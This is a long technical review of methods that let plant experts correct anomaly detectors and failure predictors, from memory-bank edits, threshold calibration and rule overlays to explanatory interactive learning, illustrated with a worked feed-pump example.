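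The researchers write that ten samples plus corrections outperform hundreds of samples without them. This clearly holds for metal nuts, but the full toothbrush set has only 60 images, so it can't support a claim about hundreds. For pills, capsules and screws, the corrected model was still far behind. Correcting the full bank gave even better results, 0.927 for toothbrushes and 0.989 for metal nuts.

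Corrections to full banks were riskier. Without the gate, four categories improved, but six got worse or stayed flat, with losses of up to 0.047. With the gate, the same four improved and only one category, grid, was significantly worse, by 0.031. The researchers have no remedy for grid. The gate admitted about 230 patches per correction in that category, so they conclude that gaps in the bank did not cause the errors.

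In every category that got worse on the held-out images, AUROC on the review pool still rose. A quality engineer who checked only whether the corrected images now scored properly would have seen steady progress and missed the decline.

### Simulated inspectors and wrong labels

No inspector took part in this study either. A program supplied the verdicts from the dataset's labels, so they were always right. It also used the labels to present only the images that the model had misclassified.

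For toothbrushes with a full bank, the correction process reached 0.972 without the gate, after an average of 12.6 reviews. Adding every good image in the pool reached 0.974 but required about 29 labels, because someone has to inspect the whole pool to find the good images. The paper concludes that corrections take 43% as much work as a complete review. But a real inspector does not know in advance which alarms are false, and has to check the correct ones too. The process therefore saves work only where someone already inspects every alarm and would also learn of the missed defects.

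The toothbrush pool also contained only about eight good images. The process added an average of 7.6 of them, so it is not surprising that this worked about as well as adding them all.

Abbas and colleagues calculated how much harm a wrong label could do, but did not test it. If an inspector marks a defective product as normal, up to 784 of its patches can enter the bank. That is a few per cent of a bank of 12,000 patches, the largest size they allowed, but ten times the original content of a new bank of 78. The novelty gate would probably not help much, because it admits the patches least like the bank, which are the ones that show the defect. The method is therefore most vulnerable to wrong labels on new production lines, where it also brings the largest gains. The researchers suggest letting inspectors refer doubtful cases to someone else without changing the bank.

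### Why "normal" labels teach more than "defect" labels

Abbas and colleagues compared the two kinds of verdict by repeating the toothbrush test with one kind at a time, again without the gate.

| Verdicts the program used | Mean number of corrections | AUROC on held-out images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.826 |
| "Normal" only | 7.5 | 0.972 |
| "Defect" only | 8.8 | 0.814 |
| Both | 12.6 | 0.972 |

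All the improvement came from dismissed alarms, partly because the program deletes stored patches near the most isolated patch in the image, which is often not the patch that determined the score. But when the researchers deleted stored patches near the one that did, AUROC fell from 0.811 to about 0.55, barely better than guessing. Such a large drop is hard to ignore, although they ran that test only once and held out no images.

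A missed defect gets a low anomaly score because it resembles something normal. Deleting the normal patches near it raises its score, but also raises the scores of good products with the same appearance. The bank is already only a 1% sample of the normal patches, so few similar ones remain to match those products.

A "normal" verdict also carries more information than a "defect" verdict, because it means that all 784 patches are acceptable, while "defect" means that at least one is not, without indicating which. Because good products resemble each other, an added normal patch will match many future images, whereas the next defect may look quite different from the last.

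The researchers also tried adding defect patches instead of deleting normal ones. They stored patches from confirmed defects in a second bank, alongside the normal bank, and scored each image by which bank it was closer to. AUROC fell by 0.226 for pills and 0.299 for screws, while cables showed no clear difference from the standard method. The defect bank, built from about 28 rejected images, made large areas of normal appearance look defective.

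The same asymmetry appears in detectors for sensor data. The correction procedure in DAICS handles false alarms but not missed attacks. Alamir and Dion's detector handles both. It stores each sensor's level changes during normal operation, along with the ranges and typical combinations of the other readings at those times. If an operator marks a period as normal, the detector adds any new changes and combinations and widens the ranges. If the operator reports a missed anomaly, it deletes the stored combinations that correlate strongly with that anomaly. Alamir and Dion call this deletion challenging because narrowing what counts as normal can cause more false alarms.

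All three detectors model normal behaviour, but fault labels can matter more in a model that learns to separate faults from normal cases. TAMIS, for example, trains a classifier to combine the scores of two simple detectors, and its data contain about 17 normal days for every anomaly. Another example of a rare kind of anomaly may therefore add much more than another normal day.

### Adjusting only the alarm threshold

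A plant can also change the alarm threshold instead of the model. In the bottle cap example, raising the threshold from 6 to 10 stops the alarms about the printed mark, but it also lets through a scratch that scores 8, which the memory-bank correction would still catch. A threshold can't separate one harmless feature from anything else that raises the score, but it can come with a guarantee about false alarms.

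*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) sets the threshold from the scores of images that someone has verified as normal. These must be separate from the training images. With 150 verified images and a target of at most 10% false alarms, the threshold is the ninth-highest score.

Each verified image has a 10% chance of scoring in the top tenth of all normal scores. If at least nine of the 150 do, the ninth-highest score is in that top tenth, so at most 10% of future normal images can exceed it. The binomial probability of this is 96.9%. The result holds for any detector and any distribution of scores, as long as the verified images are independent and come from the same distribution as future normal images.

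Stricter targets require more verified images. The most cautious threshold is the highest score among these images. With n images and a target rate α, this threshold misses the target only if none of the images falls in the top α of normal scores, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05, so a target of 10% requires 29 images, 5% requires 59, and 1% requires 299. With 150 images, the lowest achievable target is 1.98%.

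Deng tested the method with three detectors on real production defects, photographed in three ways. With a target false alarm rate of 10%, the average rate on further normal images was between 4.8% and 6.8%. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, and the detectors caught just 9% to 71% of the small defects. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.974 missed 29% of them, and the share it caught ranged from 46% to 88% depending on which normal images were used for training and calibration.

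The expert has to verify images from a random sample of normal products, most of which never caused an alarm. A threshold based only on dismissed alarms would be too high, because they all have high scores.

A new line with only a few good images can't support a strict false alarm target. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a related approach that compares each new score with a reference sample of normal scores. With four reference images, a new normal image has a one in five chance of scoring highest, so no target below 20% is possible. With ten, the limit is about 9%. Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, tested four images with a 20% target. When they added noise to the test photographs, the false alarm rate rose to 34% on MVTec AD but stayed below the target on a second collection. A change of camera or lighting could cause a similar failure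 in a plant, and the remedy is to verify a new set of normal images.

### Choosing cases for review

Experts can review only a small share of a plant's data, so someone must decide what to show them. The most common choice is to show them the alarms, as DAICS does. TAMIS ranks its alerts and puts only the most serious deviations in the daily report, which EDF's experts say helps them decide what to deal with first.

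Researchers often recommend *active learning*, in which the model selects the cases whose labels should improve it most. The usual version, uncertainty sampling, selects the cases closest to the alarm threshold. Abbas and colleagues compared this with a random order and found no significant difference in the final result for any of the 15 categories. For metal nuts, both orders ended at the same level, but uncertainty sampling reached its best result after four reviews, while the random order took nine.

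One reason is that the reviews usually covered all the errors in the pool, after which the order no longer matters. A plant with thousands of doubtful cases and time to review only 30 might see a larger difference. The screw category gives some evidence against this, since 30 reviews were not enough to cover all the errors and the two orders still gave similar gains, 0.040 and 0.043. Abbas and colleagues also retract an earlier finding, based on a single division of the images, that random order was better in nine of 11 categories.

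Another disadvantage of uncertainty sampling is that people are more likely to mislabel the cases a model is uncertain about, as *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) notes. For example, a part with a faint mark may be borderline for the inspector too. The comparison on MVTec AD could not show this problem because the simulated inspectors never made such mistakes.

Other methods make assumptions that often don't hold in plants. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) criticises an earlier method for assuming that every round of review includes at least one real anomaly. If EDF's annotated days are typical, ten days picked at random contain no anomaly 57% of the time. *FuDU* (2026) points out that most active learning methods for finding defects in images choose which images to label from a stored pool, whereas on an inspection line the method has to decide whether to request a label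 as each image arrives.

Reviewing alarms alone also means that nobody looks for missed faults. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, have the expert label every flagged case and a small random share of the others. If the expert sees one in ten of the unflagged cases, each anomaly among them counts as ten. From these counts, the system estimates what share of anomalies it accepts as normal, and it sets the threshold so that even a cautious estimate stays below a limit such as 5%. (The paper calls these accepted anomalies false positives, so its guarantee concerns missed faults, while Deng's concerns false alarms.)

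At first the expert has to label everything, until enough anomalies have arrived for a reliable estimate. The researchers' upper bound on this waiting period rises at least in proportion to how rare anomalies are. In their simulations, one case in five was an anomaly. At EDF's rate of one in 18, the bound would be at least 3.6 times as high.

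## Editing or overriding the rule itself

An expert can state what the rule should be instead of labelling cases one at a time. Methods differ in where they put the stated rule, and this affects which alarms disappear.

In an invented example, a failure predictor for a plant's feed pump uses vibration, bearing temperature and other readings. It has learned the rule "if the pump vibrates at more than 4 mm/s, it will fail within a month". It has also learned, correctly, that a hot bearing precedes a failure. A crew then replaces the pump with a larger one that runs safely at up to 6 mm/s. On Monday, the new pump vibrates at 5 mm/s with its bearing at 55 °C, and the predictor raises a false alarm. On Friday, the pump again vibrates at 5 mm/s, but a real fault has heated the bearing to 85 °C. A good correction prevents the false alarm on Monday while still letting the predictor raise an alarm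 on Friday.

Most methods for entering such a correction are from 2024 or earlier, so their test results are dated. The tests also used public datasets, office computers and network traffic rather than plant equipment.

### Overlays

Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, describe an *overlay*, a layer that applies an expert's edits at once and leaves the model underneath unchanged. It works in three steps:

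1. A separate program describes the model's behaviour in short if-then rules, and the expert sees the rule that matches a prediction.
2. The expert edits the rule by adding or deleting a condition, changing a limit or changing the conclusion. The overlay stores the old and the edited version.
3. When the model's prediction for a new record conflicts with an edited rule, the overlay moves the relevant input across the old limit and runs the model again.

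In the pump example, the technician changes the vibration limit from 4 to 6 mm/s. Monday's reading of 5 meets the old rule but not the edited one, so the overlay replaces it with 3, one unit below the old limit. The predictor receives this value with a bearing temperature of 55 °C and no longer raises an alarm. On Friday it also receives a vibration of 3, but it still raises an alarm because the bearing is at 85 °C.

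Daly and colleagues call this a *soft constraint*, because the model still makes the final prediction. With a *hard constraint*, the overlay returns the edited rule's conclusion directly. This is certain to stop Monday's alarm, but it also stops Friday's. Hard constraints are meant for rules that allow no exceptions, such as legal requirements.

A soft constraint can also have no effect, because the short rules only approximate the model. In the tests, they were 90% to 99% accurate. If the predictor's real limit is 2.5 mm/s for some combinations of the other readings, a replacement value of 3 mm/s will still cause an alarm in those cases.

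The tests used four public datasets, with a program in place of the expert. The program drew its corrections from rules learned from all the data, apparently including the records held out for testing, so the results are probably too favourable. Soft constraints improved accuracy between retrainings. They usually beat hard constraints, except on tic-tac-toe, where explicit rules fully determine the result. When the model had learned from only 2% of the data, however, hard constraints overtook ordinary labelling and retraining, while soft constraints soon fell behind it. Moving an input across a limit helps little if the model has learned almost nothing about the other inputs. Daly and colleagues suggest that a widening gap between the two kinds of constraint could therefore be a signal to retrain.

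### FROTE: turning a rule into training data

An overlay never removes the false rule from the model, and the edits accumulate. Some of the same researchers later argued that a model with many such patches becomes hard to maintain. Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, turn each *feedback rule*, an if-then statement from the expert, into artificial training records and retrain the model on them. If the plant allows it, the team first relabels or drops old records that contradict the rule. FROTE then proceeds as follows:

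1. It collects the training records that meet the rule's condition. If there are fewer than six, it drops parts of the condition, starting with the part whose removal brings in the most records.
2. It picks some of these records at random. For each one, it picks one of the five most similar records that meet the same condition and creates a new record at a random point between the two.
3. It makes sure that the new record meets the original condition in full, and labels it with the rule's conclusion.
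4. It adds the new records to the training data and retrains the model.
5. It keeps the new records if the model's score improves and discards them if not. Then it returns to step 2.

In the tests, the process stopped after 200 rounds at most, or once the new records amounted to about half of the original data. The score has two parts:

S = cA + (1 − c)F

Here c is the share of records that meet a feedback rule's condition, A is the share of those records where the model's prediction matches the rule, and F is the model's F1 on all other records. A model that follows the rule but gets worse on other records can therefore score lower overall. When choosing records, FROTE weights A and F equally because the value of c in future data is unknown.

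Suppose the technician writes "if the pump is the new model and vibrates at 4 to 6 mm/s, then it is sound". No old record meets both conditions, because the new pump has just arrived. FROTE drops the condition "the pump is the new model" and finds 300 records of the old pump vibrating at 4 to 6 mm/s. One has a vibration of 4.4 mm/s and a bearing temperature of 74 °C, and another has 5.2 mm/s and 82 °C. FROTE creates a record halfway between them, with 4.8 mm/s and 78 °C, assigns it to the new pump and labels it "sound".

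This would stop Monday's alarm but could also stop Friday's. The 300 records come from a pump that was about to fail, so many include a hot bearing, and the model learns from them that a hot bearing is harmless in the new pump. The technician can prevent this by adding "and the bearing is below 70 °C" to the rule. An overlay with a soft constraint doesn't need this condition, because it changes only the vibration.

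Rules from different experts can conflict. A process engineer might add "if the bearing is above 80 °C, then the pump is failing", which contradicts the technician's original rule on Friday. Alkan and colleagues give three ways to resolve this before FROTE starts:

- Exclude the overlap from both rules. The original training data then determine what the model learns about a new pump with a hot bearing.
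- Write a separate rule for the overlap that averages the two conclusions, for example a 50% chance of failure.
- Ask the two experts to agree.

For the pump, asking the technician is clearly best, since they probably forgot to mention the bearing. Averaging would leave permanent uncertainty because of an oversight. None of the three options deals with a rule that was right when the expert wrote it but is now out of date.

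FROTE improved the score more than relabelling alone for three types of model on eight public datasets. The gain was largest when few or no training records met the rule, as is usual just after a replacement. FROTE also beat the overlay. The table shows the average change in score on held-out data after three feedback rules.

| Dataset and model | Overlay, soft constraint | Overlay, hard constraint | FROTE |
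| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | −0.008 | −0.237 | +0.030 |
| Breast cancer, random forest | +0.001 | −0.215 | +0.041 |
| Breast cancer, LightGBM | +0.006 | −0.207 | +0.033 |
| Mushrooms, logistic regression | +0.001 | −0.158 | +0.014 |
| Mushrooms, random forest | +0.001 | −0.153 | +0.009 |
| Mushrooms, LightGBM | −0.017 | −0.150 | +0.009 |

This comparison puts the overlay at a disadvantage, because the overlay was designed for small adjustments, such as moving a limit from 4 to 6. The feedback rules were random distortions of rules that described the model, with a comparison reversed, a limit changed or a condition added. If a distortion turns "vibration above 4" into "vibration of at most 4", a hard constraint reverses every correct alarm above 4, which probably explains the large losses. Because the rules were random, the experiment shows only that FROTE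 makes a model follow the rules it receives without getting much worse elsewhere, not whether it makes the model more accurate about the world.

The overlay takes effect immediately, while FROTE may need up to 200 retrainings. A plant could therefore use an overlay on the day of the replacement and retrain the model with FROTE later.

### Averaging the expert's rule with the model

An expert's rule of thumb may be useful without being reliable enough to override a model. Nikitin and Kaski (2021), in *Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation*, give such rules a limited influence. While working with a telecom company, they had noticed that maintenance experts could explain their own rules of thumb, and that these rules improved a model's predictions. In their method, an expert who sees a wrong prediction states a rule, and the system remembers the case that prompted it. The rules together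 produce a score R for a new record x:

R(x) = σ(θ₁s₁(x)f₁(x) + θ₂s₂(x)f₂(x) + …)

Here f₁(x) is the output of the first rule, s₁(x) is the similarity between x and the case that prompted the rule, and θ₁ is the rule's weight, which the system learns from data or a person sets. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The final score is a weighted average of R and the model's own prediction M:

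C(x) = αM(x) + (1 − α)R(x)

On Monday, M is 0.90. The technician's rule outputs 1 if the new pump vibrates at less than 6 mm/s, and its weight is −3 because a low reading is evidence against a failure. The technician wrote the rule in response to Monday's reading, so the similarity is 1 and R = σ(−3) = 0.05. With α = 0.5, the final score is 0.47, just under an alarm threshold of 0.5. On Friday, M is 0.95. The rule's condition still holds, but the hot bearing makes the reading less similar to Monday's. If the similarity is 0.4, R = σ(−1.2) = 0.23 and the final score is 0.59. The alarm sounds because the similarity weighting weakens the rule, even though the rule doesn't mention the bearing.

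The result depends heavily on α. In a test on product reviews, the method worked well with α around 0.85. At that value, Monday's score would be 0.77 and the false alarm would continue. A technician who has just explained that the pump is sound may find the continued alarm hard to accept.

In an early experiment, rules had an advantage over labels. The data were artificial, and the relation between inputs and outcome changed completely between the old and the new data. A model trained on the old data was right in 0.5% of new cases. Labels from simulated experts raised this to 100%, but accuracy on the old data fell to zero. Rules raised accuracy on new cases to 88% and kept it at 100% on the old data, which is a benefit for a plant that alternates between two feedstocks. However, the simulated experts had learned their rules from both the old and the new data.

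The main test is in *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations* (Nikitin and Kaski, 2022). It used 21 days of data from 1,075 employees' office computers rather than plant equipment. The model used about 32 hours of readings, such as processor load and installed drivers, to predict whether a computer would have an unusually high number of system errors and warnings over the next five days. This is a looser criterion than a breakdown. Experts gave their rules in ordinary language, and someone translated them into code by hand.

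| Expert rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Twenty rules raised F1 by 0.04 by detecting more malfunctions, though they also produced a few more false alarms. The form of the rules may explain this. In the 2022 version, each rule returns a probability of malfunction, and the system can average the results instead of applying σ. A rule that returns zero then adds nothing to the sum, just like a rule that does not apply. With positive weights, such rules can flag malfunctions that the model missed but can't identify a particular alarm as false.

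Simulated experts brought a far larger gain, from 0.34 to 0.57, on data from 1,000 simulated machines. These "experts" were decision trees trained on about three quarters of the training data, so they were in effect additional models. The original model was also weak, which left more room for improvement. The result therefore provides little evidence of what people can contribute.

Nikitin and Kaski also ran the system for a month at a company and had experts investigate its warnings on several days. There were between 3 and 26 warnings on each of those days, and most led to a maintenance ticket. The company's users had been reporting about six problems a day, and the system found more than three a day, so the researchers expect up to 50% fewer user reports in the long run. The trial did not compare the system with and without the experts' rules. The work was manageable, since checking the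 warnings, including calls to customers, took about four hours a week.

### Ripple-down rules

Researchers developed *ripple-down rules* in the 1980s while maintaining a medical expert system, a program made of hand-written rules. The expert corrects a faulty rule by attaching an exception to it instead of editing it, and the system stores the case that prompted the exception as a *cornerstone case*. If no rule applies to a case, the expert adds a new rule as an alternative. *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014) describes how the program runs the problem case through the tree of rules and attaches the correction to the last rule it evaluated, so the expert does not need to understand the whole tree.

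Compton, Cao and Kerr point out in *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2004) that an expert who made a rule too general the first time may well make the correction too general too. Therefore, before accepting an exception, the system needs to check that cases the old rule handled correctly will still get the same answer.

Suppose the predictor's vibration rule has a stored case from March, when the old pump vibrated at 4.8 mm/s and failed. The technician's first attempt at an exception is "unless the vibration is below 6 mm/s". This would also apply to the March case and reverse a correct diagnosis, so the technician has to state what differs between the two cases and adds "and the pump is the new model". On Friday, the exception wrongly stops the alarm, and the technician attaches an exception to the exception:

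- If the vibration is above 4 mm/s, then the pump is failing.
  - Except if the pump is the new model and the vibration is below 6 mm/s, then it is sound.
    - Except if the bearing is above 80 °C, then it is failing.

Checking the exception against the stored case forced the technician to limit it to the new pump. But because the stored case came from the old pump, the check could not reveal that the exception ignored the bearing. Compton and colleagues acknowledge that such testing is only as good as the available cases. The method also needs a recorded difference between the two cases. If the log does not show which pump was installed, the technician can separate them only by some other reading, which may have nothing to do with the reason for the exception.

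After a pump is replaced, protecting the old case may not be worthwhile. Yet the old pump's rule and case stay in the tree, which grows with every correction. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) shows that the method is still in use, in that paper for setting the goals of software agents. Its tree starts with a default rule that returns no goal, and each correction adds a branch and a stored case.

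Ripple-down rules can correct a faulty rule even when it is not readable. Compton and colleagues extend the method so that each component can be any program, which lets an exception correct the output of a neural network. In the cases it covers, the exception works like an overlay with a hard constraint, but unlike the overlay, it is checked against earlier cases.

### Patching an extracted rule set

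Some systems convert a trained detector into explicit rules and run the rules instead. Operators can then correct only the affected rules, without retraining the detector. *Genos* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) converts detectors for computer network traffic in this way. Its program divides the possible readings into regions and, for each region, gives the lower and upper limits of normal traffic for each input. Anything outside the limits triggers an alarm. In one set of tests, each detector needed fewer than 30 rules.

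When a network operator reports a batch of false alarms, Genos corrects them in one of two ways. It uses *patching* if the alarms fell just outside a region of normal traffic. Patching assumes that the region's limits matched the original detector poorly, so Genos adds a new rule around the false alarms and extends it by testing nearby points on the detector. Genos uses *excluding* if the original detector classified the whole region containing the alarms as abnormal. It cuts the smallest box that contains the false alarms out of that region and treats everything inside the box as normal.

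Excluding would suit the new pump better, because a detector trained on the old pump classifies 5 mm/s as abnormal. Suppose the technician reports ten false alarms with vibrations of 4.7 to 5.2 mm/s and bearing temperatures of 52 to 58 °C. The exclusion box covers exactly these ranges. Monday's alarm stops, and Friday's remains because 85 °C lies outside the box. But a harmless reading of 5.6 mm/s next week will cause another alarm, because the technician knew the limit was 6 mm/s but had no way to enter it with this method.

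On two public datasets, the false alarm rate fell steadily as Genos learned from more false alarms, and it still detected attacks about as well as before. It also changed far fewer rules than a method that retrained the detector and extracted all the rules again. Otherwise, a small update can have large effects. In one example, adding false alarms equal to 0.24% of the data changed the structure of an entire decision tree.

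### Editing the curves of an additive model

An *additive model* makes a prediction by summing a separate contribution from each input. Each contribution is a curve that a person can look at and redraw. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for making these edits, designed with doctors in mind. In its example, a model predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia, and a doctor who expects the risk to rise gradually between the ages of 81 and 87 can replace the model's uneven curve there with a smooth one. The tool immediately recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which patients the edit affects. It also keeps a history in which the doctor can record the reason for an edit or undo it.

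An additive failure predictor for the pump might calculate

log-odds of failure = −3 + v(vibration) + b(bearing temperature)

where log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%. Suppose v is 0 up to 4 mm/s and 4 above that, and b is 0 for a cool bearing and 3.5 at 85 °C. On Monday, the log-odds are −3 + 4 = 1, which is a probability of 73%. The technician drags the curve down to 0 between 4 and 6 mm/s. Monday's probability falls to 5%. Friday's log-odds are now −3 + 3.5 = 0.5, or 62%, so the alarm remains. Like the soft constraint, the edit leaves the evidence from the bearing intact, and here the technician can see exactly what has changed.

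The accuracy display could mislead the technician, however, because the correct edit would lower the displayed accuracy. The display uses recorded data, and all the records between 4 and 6 mm/s come from the old pump, which really was failing. The list of affected records would be more helpful, because the technician could see that they all date from before the replacement.

A single curve also applies to every machine the model covers, so if the plant has ten other pumps of the old type, the edit stops their correct alarms too. An interaction term, which depends on two inputs together, could give the new pump its own vibration curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a later paper on the same tool, describes how users can inspect and edit such terms, but the model must already contain the term they need.

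### Rules for language-model agents

A diagnostic agent based on a large language model can receive rules as plain text in its instructions. For the pump, the technician could write, "We replaced the feed pump on 3 May. The new one runs safely at up to 6 mm/s." This takes no programming, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will apply the rule correctly and only where it applies.

In July 2026, Gopal and Krishnan measured both the benefit and the harm of such rules in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* The data came from cloud software services, not plant equipment. For each 30-minute period with a failure, an agent received the unusual readings and had to identify details such as the faulty component, the fault type and when the fault began. The agent used GPT-5.2, which is no longer among the leading models.

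The researchers compared two main kinds of rules, neither written by operators. They wrote the "manual" rules with an AI coding assistant after looking at a sample of failures and their correct answers. For the "mined" rules, they gave a language model the correct answers to 70 failures in one cloud installation, had it work out what the agent had overlooked, and condensed the results into 158 rules. They then tested these rules on a second installation.

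| Rules and test data | Cases | Right without rules | Helped | Hurt | Right with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual, first installation | 70 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 18 |
| Manual, second installation | 78 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 19 |
| Manual, bank | 136 | 38 | 22 | 10 | 50 |
| Manual, telecom | 51 | 18 | 13 | 2 | 29 |
| Mined, second installation | 78 | 11 | 19 | 2 | 28 |

"Helped" counts the cases that were wrong without the rules and right with them, and "hurt" counts the reverse. Every set of rules helped more cases than it hurt, but each hurt some. The manual rules made between 11% and 33% of the previously correct answers wrong. An operator who supplies a rule and sees more correct diagnoses overall would not notice this loss without rechecking the old cases.

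Only the two rows for the second installation are fair tests, because the researchers wrote the other manual rules using failures from the same data. The mined rules produced a convincingly large gain there, though each result comes from a single run. A control document that a language model wrote from only the names of the faults and measurements led to 15 correct answers, so the benefit of the mined rules came largely from the evidence in past failures, not general knowledge. For fault types with only one or two examples in the first installation, the mined rules did not help the agent name the fault more often in the second.

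The agent's standard instructions also contained a harmful rule, which was to prefer the component whose readings became unusual first. The rule would have looked sensible to any expert who reviewed it, because causes come before effects. But faults in the first installation were typically less than 30 minutes apart, so many periods probably began with unusual readings left over from the previous fault. When the researchers deleted only this rule in the second installation, correct answers rose from 11 to 19, as many as with the whole set of manual rules, and the typical error in the starting time fell from 700 seconds to 34. They ran this comparison only once and did not test it for significance.

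The wording of a rule may affect how well it works on other equipment. For one type of fault, the manual rules set a fixed limit of 100 megabytes per reading, while the mined rules described a jump from almost nothing to a very large value. Gopal and Krishnan suggest that this difference may be one reason the mined rules worked in a new installation. The technician's limit of 6 mm/s is also fixed, so it may be wrong again after the next replacement. A rule such as "raise an alarm if the vibration rises well above its level in the pump's first week" would still work after a change of pump, but it would miss a pump that a crew had installed badly.

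## Correcting which inputs a model relies on

*Explanatory interactive learning* retrains a model from experts' comments on its explanations, so an expert can correct it without knowing the right rule. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, describe it as a loop:

1. The program picks a record, and the model predicts its label.
2. An explanation method scores how much each input contributed to the prediction.
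3. The expert checks both. If the prediction is wrong, the expert supplies the correct label. If it is right but depends on an irrelevant input, the expert marks that input.
4. The program retrains the model and picks another record.

Relabelling can't help when a correct prediction has a wrong reason, because the label is already right.

### An example with a bypass tag

Suppose all of a pump's failure records come from one week, when a bypass around a filter happened to be open. A failure predictor uses two inputs: the vibration v, in mm/s above the healthy level, and a sensor tag b, which is 1 when the bypass is open and 0 otherwise. It has learned

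log-odds of failure = −4 + v + 6b

In a typical failure record, the vibration v is 3 and the bypass tag b is 1, so the log-odds are 5 and the predicted probability of failure is 99%. The explanation shows that the tag contributes 6 to the log-odds and the vibration contributes 3. The technician accepts the prediction but marks the tag as irrelevant. A model that ignored the tag might instead learn log-odds of −5 + 3v.

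| Pump | Bypass | In the training data? | Predicted probability of failure, original model | Model that ignores the tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | Closed | Yes | 2% | 1% |
| Failing | Open | Yes | 99% | 98% |
| Failing | Closed | No | 27% | 98% |
| Healthy | Open | No | 88% | 1% |

The models are almost equally accurate on the recorded combinations, so ordinary training does not favor the second one. Each correction method favors it in a different way.

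### Penalising the wrong reason

The first method, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017, adds a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, give the loss as

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d Aₙ_d (∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

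The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. yₙₖ is 1 if record n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class. The second term penalises the model for relying on inputs it should ignore. Aₙ_d is 1 if the expert marked input d of record n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and the derivative measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in that input. The third term, also standard, keeps the model's weights θᵢ small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

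For the bypass tag, the derivative is 6(1 − 2p), where p is the predicted probability of failure. In the failure record, p is 0.993, so the derivative is −5.92 and its square is 35. The first term for the same record is only 0.007. Training can therefore greatly reduce the loss by shrinking the tag's weight and using vibration to predict the failures.

If λ₁ is too small, the model keeps using the tag, and if it is too large, the model becomes less accurate. Ross and colleagues advise choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms have similar orders of magnitude. The method needs a model with useful derivatives, such as a neural network, so it does not work for ordinary decision trees.

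### CAIPI: turning a correction into examples

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, changes the training data instead of the loss, so it works with any type of model. For each input the expert marks, the program makes one or more copies of the record with that input changed and the label kept the same. The new value can be random, a fixed alternative or a value from another record with the same label.

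In the pump example, the program copies the failure record and sets the bypass tag to 0. The original model gives this copy a 27% probability of failure, so the copy's loss is 1.3, about 200 times that of the original record. Retraining then has to put more weight on the vibration. Taking the new value from another failure record would leave the tag unchanged, because the bypass was open in every failure record.

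Adding copies of failure records corrects only half of the false rule. Every record with an open bypass is still a failure, so the model can still treat an open bypass as a warning. The technician therefore also needs to mark the bypass tag on some healthy records, so that the program adds copies labeled "healthy" that have an open bypass.

Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI on small pictures of clothing with a grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures, the patch's shade indicated the type of clothing, but in the test pictures it was random. Accuracy on the test pictures was 48% without corrections. With one, three and five altered copies per training picture, it rose to 82%, 85% and 86%. Using the explanation penalty gave 85%. A program supplied the corrections, which were always right and complete.

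The methods performed less well on ordinary photographs. In February 2026, Satriani and colleagues compared them on 1,830 photographs of people, which a network had to classify by gender. They marked everything outside the people's outlines as irrelevant. Without corrections, the background received 74% of the total score in the heat maps. The penalty reduced this share to between 64% and 69%, CAIPI to 58% at best, and a combination of the two to 49% at best. Accuracy usually fell by several percentage points. CAIPI raised it only once, from 74.6% to 75.4%, a difference of about two of the 257 test photographs.

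Corrections usually helped more on photographs that the model had classified correctly and confidently than on uncertain ones. Plants that ask experts to review only uncertain cases may therefore miss some of the most useful corrections.

### The plant-disease experiment

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues had a plant biologist correct a network that recognised a fungal disease of sugar beet. They photographed leaf discs on a nutrient gel, which gave 2,410 images, 504 of healthy leaves and 1,906 of infected ones. The camera recorded wavelengths from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, a range that extends beyond visible light.

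The network reached a balanced accuracy of 99%, which is the average of its accuracy on healthy leaves and on infected leaves. Guessing would score 50%. The result was suspiciously high, because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Heat maps showed that the network recognised infected samples by the gel, which reflected light differently under infected leaves.

The biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, so the team could mark everything outside the leaf in every image. They then retrained the network with the penalty applied to a late layer instead of the pixels. They had no test images without the misleading gel, so they replaced the background of the existing test images with a uniform colour.

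| Images | Background in the test | Without correction | With correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All wavelengths | Original | 99% | 95% |
| All wavelengths | Average colour of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| All wavelengths | Average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Red, green and blue only | Original | 89% | 87% |

On the original images, the correction seems to make the network perform worse. Its benefit appears only in tests where the network can no longer infer the answer from the gel. In one of these tests, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing.

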